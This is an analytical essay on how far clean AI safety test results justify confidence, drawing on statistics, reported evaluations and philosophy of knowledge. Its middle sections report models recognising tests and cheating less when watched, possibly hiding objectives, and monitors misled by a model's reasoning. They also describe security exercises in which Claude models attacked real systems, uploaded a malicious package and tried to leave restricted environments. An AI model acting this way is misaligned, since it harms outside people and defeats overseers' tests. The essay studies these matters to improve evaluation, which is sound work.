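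In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how errors cluster. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five succeeded on only 86% of families on average when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

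If the 16 answers had been independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would have succeeded on about 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because models tend to repeat their errors on the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the study, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to be right four times in a row, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Asking it the same question again would therefore have added almost nothing to n.

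Rephrasing the question added much more. Among the twelve best models, an error on one version only weakly predicted an error on the other three, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while errors on the other three were rare. A tester whose pool held only those three versions would have missed a weakness that most of the models shared.

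These results may not apply to refusals, since a jailbreak that works in one phrasing may work in many. The 86% figure is also not an estimate of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their calibration models had answered incorrectly.

Developers count trials differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results of zero or near zero and found that OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used as n in the formula without adjustment. The paper also warns that a reported 0% need not mean zero failures. If a developer rounds to the nearest whole per cent, "0%" of 1,000 responses could include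 four failures, which would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

If a grader misses a share m of real failures, a run with no detected failures bounds only the rate of failures the grader would have caught, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing half of all failures doubles the bound. With 30,000 prompts, missing 90% raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the grader cannot recognise some kind of failure, such as a correct synthesis route in unfamiliar notation, the test gives no bound for that kind.

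Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade the answers and another to check only the answers marked wrong. The second model judged that just 3% of those might be right. A safety test instead needs a check on a sample of the responses that the grader marked as harmless.

### The error floor

So far, the run has been honest and the equipment has worked. Now suppose there is a probability q that a false claim passes for reasons unrelated to the trials: someone rigged the run, the software recorded every response as a refusal, or the test measured the wrong thing. One way to rig a run is to repeat it with new random seeds until it passes. If s is the soundness error of an honest run, a false claim passes with probability

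q + (1 − q)s

Adding random trials shrinks s towards zero but leaves q unchanged, so the chance of a wrong pass never falls below q, the error floor. Since a true claim passes with probability at most 1, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q. The reader should estimate q for the case where the claim is false, because a developer with a bad model has more reason to rig the test.

The table gives the largest possible likelihood ratio after a clean run, for the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time.

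| Clean prompts | q = 0 | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 959 | 99.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | more than 10^43 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A reader who puts q at 1% learns almost nothing from the last 9,000 prompts. If she began at 99 to 1 against the claim, a million clean prompts could bring her only to about even odds.

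Tests in arithmetic also have a floor on their error, though a far lower one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, considered a computer that runs Rabin's test for a month between restarts. A stray cosmic ray could flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number as prime. They estimated the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for ordinary memory without error correction. After 21 rounds, the test's own chance of error is smaller than that, so the further rounds that cryptographers run to reach an error of 1 in 2^128 gain almost nothing on such a machine.

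Gunn and colleagues also found that unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. In their example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect about half the time, but 1% of line-ups are so biased that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. After three unanimous witnesses, further agreement lowers the probability of guilt, because witnesses at an unbiased line-up would have disagreed by then.

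A clean safety test can be too good in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks that an acceptable model fails on 0.5% of prompts, an unacceptable one fails on 1%, and 1% of tests would pass any model. Then 500 clean prompts multiply her odds that the model is acceptable by about 5.5, but 1,000 multiply them by only 1.7. She begins to suspect the test because even an acceptable model should have failed about five times in 1,000 prompts. A few recorded failures would have reassured her more. The clean run is less suspicious if she thinks the model might be close to perfect.

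More trials cannot lower q, so the remedy is to make the test more trustworthy or to run a second one. If two tests each have a floor of 1% and go wrong independently, the chance that both go wrong and pass a false claim is 1 in 10,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because the teams made similar mistakes. Two evaluations that use the same pool of prompts or grading model share part of their floor, and passing both does not reduce that part.

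## Checking that behaviour in the test stands for behaviour in use

The 0.3% bound from the developer's 1,000 refusals applies only to requests drawn from the same pool and sent to the same system. Real users send other requests, and some users try hard to make the model fail. Developers also keep changing their products, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Requests that the pool leaves out

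Suppose 5% of real requests are of kinds missing from the pool. The test gives no information about those requests, so in the worst case the model fails on all of them. The failure rate in use could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%.

The problem is milder if the pool contains every request that occurs in use, but in the wrong proportions. If no request is more than w times as likely in use as in the pool, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the pool. With w = 20, a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in the pool becomes a bound of 6% in use.

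A developer can estimate w from its own traffic, but outsiders usually cannot. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from public sources to compare with test ones. They think this collection is unlikely to match any one provider's traffic.

Reweighting does not help against people who search for failures on purpose. If a model fails on one in 10,000 varied requests, someone who automates 50,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding a failure. They can then reuse or share the request that caused it, so the average failure rate no longer describes what they get from the model.

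The relevant evidence is how hard skilled people tried to break the system. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a jailbreak if one existed, finding none multiplies the odds against its existence by five. If the chance was only 20%, finding none multiplies those odds by 1.25. A reader who does not know how thorough the search was cannot choose between these figures.

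### Systems that change after the test

Outside evaluators often test an unfinished version of a model. METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR discloses this, so readers can ask what changed in between. Cryptographic methods can show whether two versions are identical, but if the versions differ, someone still has to judge whether the difference matters.

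Small differences in training can matter more than test results indicate. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

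Safeguards can also make it unclear which system a score describes. Claude Fable 5, for example, passed some requests to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer who will use the product with its safeguards needs the first set.

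A model that can only write text cannot break into anything by itself, so giving it new tools can make a previously harmless failure harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same exercise could not have produced those effects, however many times AISI ran it.

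### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Li and colleagues measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asking which were tests. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

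These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming that the models answered honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model spontaneously recognises a test. An automated judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot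 tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

Other evaluators have met the same problem:

- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.
- Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw its highest rate of such statements in Meta's Muse Spark. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, that model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning.
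- Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that awareness rose during a short training run even after his team had removed the examples that showed it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing reduced its cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one highly artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models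 behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. But a model may recognise a test without stating it, so this finding doesn't settle whether recognition changes behaviour.

According to the Longterm Wiki, training OpenAI's o3 model against deception cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while its measured awareness of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. A rise of 2.2 percentage points is too small to explain a fall of 12.6, so most of the improvement looks genuine, unless the model recognised many more tests than were measured.

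Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has detected a simulation and concluded that its actions have no consequences.

### The argument from identical records

Seth and Sankarapu object to behavioural tests for hidden properties because a model that conceals an objective can leave the same record as a model without one. Likelihood ratios show how far this objection applies. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model has no concealed objective. She gives 8% credence to an objective that the model does not hide and 2% to one that it hides successfully. The test would miss an unhidden objective only 1% of the time.

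| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of a clean record | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealed objective | 90% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Has one, does not hide it | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Has one, hides it | 2% | 100% | 2.2% |

Seth and Sankarapu are right that the clean record cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one, because it is certain under both. But it nearly eliminates the middle row, which raises the reader's odds that the model has no such objective from 9:1 to about 43:1.

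Let h be the probability that a model with the property would hide it throughout the test. Hiding adds to the error floor in the same way as a rigged run, so a clean record cannot multiply the odds of absence by more than 1/h. In the example, h is 20% (2% out of 10%), so the limit is 5. If h were 1%, the limit would be 100. If h were 90%, the limit would be about 1.1, and the test would be nearly worthless for this purpose.

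The dispute is about the size of h, and even occasional failures to recognise a test item can make hiding difficult. Suppose a model fails to recognise 10% of test items and acts on its objective in a tenth of those. Each item then has a 1% chance of exposing it, and if the items are independent, the model has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 of them unexposed. None of the models that Li and colleagues tested came close to perfect recognition.

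That argument fails, though, against a cautious model that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model does not need to recognise every test, because it can behave well whenever it is unsure. With millions of users, it may still find many occasions to misbehave. Computer scientists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient method of querying a model.

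A reader therefore has to estimate h from other evidence: how well this model recognises tests, whether it has behaved differently when it recognised one, and whether its training could have rewarded concealment. For a simple model that cannot plan, h may be close to zero. For the most capable current models, nobody has a well-founded estimate of h, and a claim of absence that depends on a small h needs evidence besides clean outputs. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

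### Evidence from inside the model

The most common tool for looking inside a model is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether some feature is present. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

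If those rates carried over to concealed objectives, then at the lower figure the probe would miss 5% of models that have one and clear 99% of models that don't. A negative result would then multiply the odds that a model has no concealed objective by about 20, raising the reader's odds from 43 to 1 to more than 800 to 1.

There are two reasons to expect less from the probe in use. The researchers measured those rates on scenarios in which they knew which responses were deceptive, and a model's real concealed objective may be represented differently inside the model. False alarms also outnumber true ones when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe with these error rates flags about 100 honest responses for every deceptive one.

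A blind auditing exercise tests people and tools together. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask teams to find it. Seth and Sankarapu report that in one such exercise, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from the data. Finding a planted objective is also different from showing that a model has no hidden objective.

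A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring probe readings. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining a probe with an experiment that disables the components thought to produce the behaviour, and with a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They admit that all three could still mislead.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because developers treat the internal parameters of their models as trade secrets. Evaluators mostly work under voluntary agreements that let them send requests and read answers. METR had ten business days of such access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

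Secure hardware could let outsiders run probes without seeing the parameters. Seth and Sankarapu consider this feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for a full set of internal tests on models above 405 billion.

### The 2026 security-test incidents

Evaluators can also be wrong about the test itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents, separate from the AISI case, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine, and its instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic believed this too, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

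In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon a task that had become impossible.

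A single good outcome in a record may be luck. In one run, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of these cases in July. The company then saw them mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.

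Anthropic has full access to the model but is still uncertain what the model believed. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, one internal tool found signs that the model took it to be real. Anthropic regards its internal evidence as weak and inconclusive, whereas probes are much more accurate on prepared examples.

In other experiments, a reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The original runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A test made of single requests would not show that the reminder's effect weakens over several turns.

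Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. None had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built simulated scenarios to fill the gap, with these results for five of the models:

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a restricted environment | Simulated attack on the Hugging Face website |
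|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

All three scenarios test whether a model oversteps limits to finish a task, yet the results differ widely. A reader who saw only the middle column would consider Mythos 5.1 nearly perfect, while one who saw only the right-hand column would pass every model. The results also do not estimate failure in use, because the automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models caused severe harm only when they correctly believed that some part of the situation was fake.

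When a model's behaviour goes wrong, the grading can go wrong too. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". After the incidents, it raised the rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty. Outsiders who had relied on the earlier rating had reason to revise their own estimates too.

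### What a judge can check

A reader does not need access to the model to ask most of the useful questions about a test.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the requests come from? | A recent sample of real use, in stated proportions | A well-known public benchmark, or no description |
| Which system did the tester run? | The released version with the same tools and safeguards | An early snapshot, with no account of later changes |
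| How long were the runs? | As long as in real use | Single questions, for a product that works alone for hours |
| Who tried to break it? | Skilled attackers, with their time and access stated | "We found no jailbreak", with no account of the search |
| Could the model recognise the test? | The tester measured recognition and its effect on behaviour | Frequent recognition, with no estimate of its effect |
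| Who checked the test environment? | Someone confirmed the network settings directly | The tester relied on what the instructions told the model |
| What supports a claim about hidden properties? | Internal evidence with known error rates on similar cases | Clean outputs alone |

A tester can estimate how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by sending the same kind of request in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary use. Suppose she sends 1,000 of each and sees no failures in the obvious tests and 12 in the disguised ones. If the form made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the probability of all 12 occurring in the disguised group would be 1 in 4,096. She should then discard the results of the obvious tests and report a failure rate of about 1.2%. If she sees no failures in either group, the result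 is reassuring only to the extent that the disguise worked, so she also needs to measure how often the model recognised the disguised requests as tests.

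## Deciding whether a passed test gives knowledge or only high probability

Suppose a tester has drawn her requests from real use, disguised them well and found no failures. She is now very confident of her claim about the model, but philosophers disagree about whether such confidence, however high, can amount to knowledge. They have argued mainly about Rabin's primality test, because its chance of error has a proven limit.

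Mathematicians use numbers that pass the test for encryption, but they do not add them to the list of largest known primes without a deductive proof. David Harel joked that probabilistic methods are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematical truth.

### Fallis's challenge to mathematicians

The philosopher Don Fallis has asked since 1997 what mathematicians gain by refusing to accept probabilistic proofs. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) defines a deductive proof as a procedure that guarantees its conclusion if someone carries it out correctly. A probabilistic proof gives no such guarantee. Fallis accepts this difference but doubts that it matters to people who want to believe truths and avoid errors.

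Deductive proofs do not give certainty either. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any map. Two groups of topologists once produced proofs of contradictory results, and nobody could find the mistake in either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up about 10,000 pages. According to Easwaran, no single person has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps.

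Fallis also compares Rabin's test with trial division, which proves that a number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root. He argues that Rabin's test can be more reliable because it needs far fewer calculations. His conclusion holds, although the number of calculations is not quite the right measure, since a slip in trial division makes a composite number look prime only if it hides a divisor. Suppose a clerk overlooks one divisor in 1,000 and, because checking for witnesses takes longer, one witness in 100. If n is the product of two different primes, only one of the candidates in trial division is a divisor, so the clerk wrongly passes n with probability 1 in 1,000. With ten rounds of Rabin's test, the probability is at most about 1 in 780,000 if the slips are independent.

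A defender of deductive proof might settle for conditional certainty: the conclusion is certain if nobody made a mistake. Rabin's test doesn't provide this, but neither do many published proofs, because they leave out steps. When Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, he relied on the claim that a formal system could reproduce his proof of the first. Mathematicians accepted the theorem even though nobody published a full proof for decades.

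A priori warrant, which does not depend on observing the physical world, does not distinguish the methods either. Rabin's test relies on a physical source of random numbers, but the accepted proof of the four-colour theorem relies on a computer. In *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, a 1997 message to a mailing list, Fallis argues that anyone who rejects probabilistic proofs for depending on physics should also doubt the four-colour proof.

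Fallis concedes that mathematicians may simply value methods that would never fail if carried out perfectly. This would explain their practice, but he finds the explanation unsatisfying because the preference doesn't make real mathematicians more accurate. Easwaran instead explains the practice by how proofs convince other people. Even if Fallis is right about accuracy, a passed test may not give knowledge, since knowledge may require more than a low chance of error. The usual argument for this requirement is based on lotteries.

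### Lottery tickets and truth-tracking

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lottery ticket holders after the draw. The first had a one in a million chance of winning and has not heard the result. Most people would deny that she knows she has lost. The second had a better chance at the start but has checked his numbers in a newspaper, which occasionally contains mistakes. Allowing for such mistakes, the chance that he has won is also one in a million, yet most people would say he knows he has lost.

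They suggest the difference is that his belief is sensitive to the truth. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If his ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number. The other holder would have had the same evidence and belief even if her ticket had won.

Easwaran uses probabilities to make a similar point about Rabin's test. A lottery's odds are the same whether a particular ticket wins or loses, so for someone who already knows the odds, they have a likelihood ratio of 1. Passing ten rounds of Rabin's test has a ratio of more than a million. He concludes that the tester is in a better position than the ticket holder, but leaves open whether this is enough for knowledge.

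Easwaran states the point in terms of the tester's credences before the test, because a prime number could not have been composite. This difficulty doesn't arise for an AI model, since the developer could have built a less safe one.

A. C. Paseau argued in 2015 that evidence short of proof can give knowledge in mathematics. Paseau, in *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, a later paper, names primality testing as a good candidate and summarises his four arguments:

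- Deduction has no special property that turns belief into knowledge and that other good evidence lacks.
- The leading general accounts of knowledge either allow such knowledge or do not apply to mathematics.
- Mathematicians know some axioms without deducing them. They adopted the axiom of replacement in set theory in the 1920s largely because it let them prove results they wanted.
- People can know physical facts without proof, and some physical facts have mathematical consequences, for example in geometry.

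*Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) develops the second argument by going through the accounts of knowledge one by one. For instance, if knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, a good primality test can supply it. An account that requires a causal link to the fact does not cover numbers at all, so it gives proof no advantage over the test.

Paseau replies to those who call proof the gold standard that there may also be a silver one. Seeing that a friend is absent from a wedding is the best way to know it, but several independent reports can give the same knowledge. This shows that knowledge need not come from the best available method, but not that Rabin's test is good enough to provide it. Paseau accepts that long odds against a lottery ticket are never enough to know that it will lose. His list of accounts of knowledge also omits at least one on which the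 test appears to fail, and Hamami uses that account to argue against the test.

### Hamami's argument

Hamami argues that anyone who accepts knowledge from Rabin's test must accept knowledge of lottery propositions too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a tester knows that n is prime only because n passed Rabin's test.
2. She also knows the theorem that a prime has no witnesses against it.
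3. She can therefore deduce, for any number b below n, that b is not a witness. If deduction from known premises gives knowledge, she knows this of every b, including those she never tried.
4. But "b is not a witness" is a lottery proposition. Imagine a lottery that draws a number below n and pays out if it is a witness. The tester has only probabilistic evidence that b would lose.
5. Almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) deny that such evidence can give knowledge of a lottery proposition.
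6. So the tester does not know that n is prime.

The earlier urn example illustrates step 4. If someone who has drawn k white balls knows that all the balls are white, she also knows that the next one will not be black. Hamami expects most readers to resist saying that she knows this before she draws the next ball, even though a black ball is extremely unlikely.

The urn may contain no black balls, whereas people often imagine a lottery as having a winner. Hamami answers with Keith DeRose's example of a billionaire who gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number out of 100 million. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, yet a ticket holder still does not seem to know that she has lost.

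Two well-known responses avoid the conclusion. One is to deny step 3, so that the tester knows n is prime without knowing that an untried number is not a witness. This is awkward in mathematics, where people establish results to deduce others from them. The other is to accept that people can know lottery propositions. Hamami has found only two epistemologists who accept this, and accepting it would allow a ticket holder to announce that she has lost before hearing the result.

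A third way out is to deny, on truth-tracking grounds, that these are lottery propositions in the relevant sense. Hamami objects that a belief about an untried number b does not track the truth, because if n were composite and every draw had missed, the tester would still believe that b is not a witness. But this objection considers only the runs in which every draw missed. If b were a witness, n would be composite, and k rounds would have detected this with probability at least 1 − 1/4^k. The belief about b is therefore as sensitive as the belief that n is prime, whereas a belief based on a lottery's odds is not sensitive at all.

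Hamami gives two further explanations of why the tester lacks knowledge. The first, from Sharon Ryan, is that a lottery ticket holder has evidence against her belief that her ticket will lose, as well as for it, because she knows that some ticket may win. Similarly, the tester knows in advance that some composite numbers will pass. This explanation seems to rule out too much knowledge, since newspaper readers also know that some results are misprinted.

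The second comes from Martin Smith, who holds that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's falsity would be abnormal and call for an explanation. A misprint calls for an explanation, but a winning ticket or an unlucky draw in Rabin's test does not. Marc Lange, whose defence of the traditional view Paseau also mentions, proposes a related condition: a person knows a claim only if she has reason to expect that, if it is false despite her evidence, something explains why. A false published theorem must have a wrong step in its proof, whereas a composite number may pass Rabin's test through bad luck alone.

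This is a better explanation because it separates the newspaper from the lottery. But it has an odd consequence for tests on real computers. After fifty rounds, bad luck is far less likely than the kind of memory fault that Gunn and colleagues considered. If a number that passed fifty rounds turned out to be composite, the tester should suspect a faulty machine, which would explain the error. So she seems to meet Lange's condition if her evidence is the machine's report, but not if her evidence is that those fifty numbers are not witnesses. It is hard to see why her knowledge should depend on how we describe her evidence.

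### What carries over to AI tests

The claim "no prompt makes this model give usable help with nerve agents" covers every untested prompt. A tester who knew it to be true could deduce that the next prompt a stranger types, however strangely worded, will not get such help, so Hamami's problem applies.

The truth-tracking defence fails here because random testing would probably have missed a one-in-a-billion trigger, so the tester would have believed the claim even if it had been false. Philosophers who disagree about whether a probabilistic test can give knowledge that a number is prime can therefore agree that a clean random sample does not give knowledge of this claim. Proving the claim would require something more, such as a theorem like the one behind randomized smoothing.

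The claim "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000" is different. If the model always answers a given request in the same way, the claim can be true even if up to 19 requests in a pool of 200,000 trigger a failure, so we can't infer from it whether any particular request will trigger one. The exception is a pool of 10,000 requests or fewer, where a rate below 1 in 10,000 means no failures at all, which makes the claim equivalent to a "never" claim.

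The tester's belief about the rate is also fairly sensitive, because if the rate had been 1 in 10,000 or more, 30,000 random requests would have revealed a failure at least 95% of the time.

But Hamami's problem arises here in another form. A tester who knows the failure rate can deduce that her clean sample was not misleading. Yet if 1,000 testers each ran the test on a model that fails once in 10,000 requests, about 50 of them would see the same clean record, and she cannot tell from her record that she is not in their position. Hamami considers the corresponding deduction about primes absurd, and anyone who agrees with him should be equally reluctant to say that the tester knows the rate.

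That reluctance would extend to opinion polls and drug trials, which use the same reasoning. Hamami denies that his argument leads to general scepticism. He says Rabin's test differs from ordinary induction, such as concluding that all ravens are black, because Rabin's tester knows beforehand that the method will sometimes give a wrong result. But a pollster knows this about polling too, so it is unclear how much everyday statistical knowledge would still count as knowledge under his argument.

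Hamami suggests that the tester knows only that n is very probably prime. The equivalent claim for an AI system is that its failure rate is very probably below 1 in 10,000. This claim is more modest, but a clean test alone does not establish it. In the earlier example where most of the models were bad to begin with, 31% of those that passed were also bad. A tester in that situation cannot know that her model is very probably good, because it has only a 69% chance of being good.

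Random sampling cannot give knowledge that a model never fails. Whether it can give knowledge of a failure rate, or only of a probability, depends on an unresolved dispute about knowledge.

### Statistical evidence in court

Courts face a similar puzzle. In an example that Enoch and colleagues discuss, a bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. A court may rely on her. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, the probability that it is responsible is the same, yet a court will usually not hold it liable.

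Philosophers have explained the difference in several ways. Judith Thomson proposed in 1986 that individual evidence must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact at issue. The bus's colour helps cause the witness's report, but the bus's part in the accident does not cause the company's market share. Enoch and colleagues point to sensitivity, meaning that the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to a different company. Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. Courts also routinely reject attempts to define reasonable doubt as a numerical probability, according to a review of her work in Jotwell.

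Some writers think the courts are wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues more narrowly that statistics should sometimes be enough for civil liability. He draws on litigation over medicines and industrial negligence to consider cases where someone in a group caused the harm but no evidence shows who. In such cases, refusing to rely on statistics protects the defendants and disadvantages the person they may have harmed.

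A test of an AI model resembles the eyewitness more than the market share, because the model's own behaviour causes the results and a worse model would probably have produced different ones. A developer's reputation is the counterpart of the market share. Suppose a regulator approves a model without testing it because 90% of the developer's earlier models were safe. The regulator would have approved the model even if it had been unsafe.

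This also matters for incentives, which Enoch and colleagues think are the law's real reason for caution about statistical evidence. If market share were enough for liability, the Blue Bus Company could not avoid liability by driving more carefully. Similarly, a developer whose reputation guarantees approval has less reason to make the next model safe. A test that unsafe models usually fail restores that reason, unless the developer can make an unsafe model pass.

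Approving a product also differs from convicting a person in who is harmed by a mistake. A wrongful conviction punishes someone for what another person did, and the state accepts many wrongful acquittals to avoid it. If a regulator rejects a safe model, the developer loses sales and patients or customers miss its benefits. If it approves an unsafe one, the model may injure people who never agreed to the risk. A regulator can therefore reasonably expect the developer to show that the model is safe, whereas a court must not expect the accused to prove innocence.

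So even someone who thinks a criminal conviction requires knowledge need not demand it for approving a product. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and his co-authors reject the demand in law too, calling it "knowledge-fetishism". They think a legal system should care about accurate verdicts and good incentives, and about knowledge only as far as it serves those goals.

### Whether a decision needs knowledge

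People often act reasonably on probabilities. Enoch and colleagues mention avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a doubtful record, which is sensible even if you do not know that today's are bad.

A regulator can decide whether to approve the models that passed a test without settling whether any tester had knowledge. Suppose the regulator expects each good model to bring $1 million in benefits and each bad one to cause $100 million in harm. In the earlier example with 900 good models and 100 bad ones, about 905 passed, including 5 bad ones. Approving them all would bring $900 million in benefits and cause $500 million in harm, a net gain. In the example with only 100 good models, 145 passed, including 45 bad ones. Approving those would bring $100 million in benefits and cause $4.5 billion in harm, a net loss.

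Hamami, however, mentions a reason to think that what people know affects what they should do. If a ticket holder knew that she had lost, it would be hard to explain why she keeps the ticket. But the size of the prize explains her behaviour just as well. A one in a million chance of $2 million is worth $2 on average, and keeping the ticket costs nothing. For the same reason, a hospital should keep monitoring a model that is 99.9% likely to be safe if the remaining risk is to patients' lives.

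Warranted trust, as defined earlier, does not require knowledge either. A sensitive test can supply the evidence it needs, even if Hamami is right that such a test gives only high probability. The developer's reputation may not supply that evidence, even if the model is safe.

The distinction still affects what a tester should say. If a tester says "the model does not help with weapons," people usually assume the tester knows this, and they may stop looking for failures. If the tester instead says "we drew 30,000 requests from this pool and saw no failures," people can judge the probability for themselves and keep checking.

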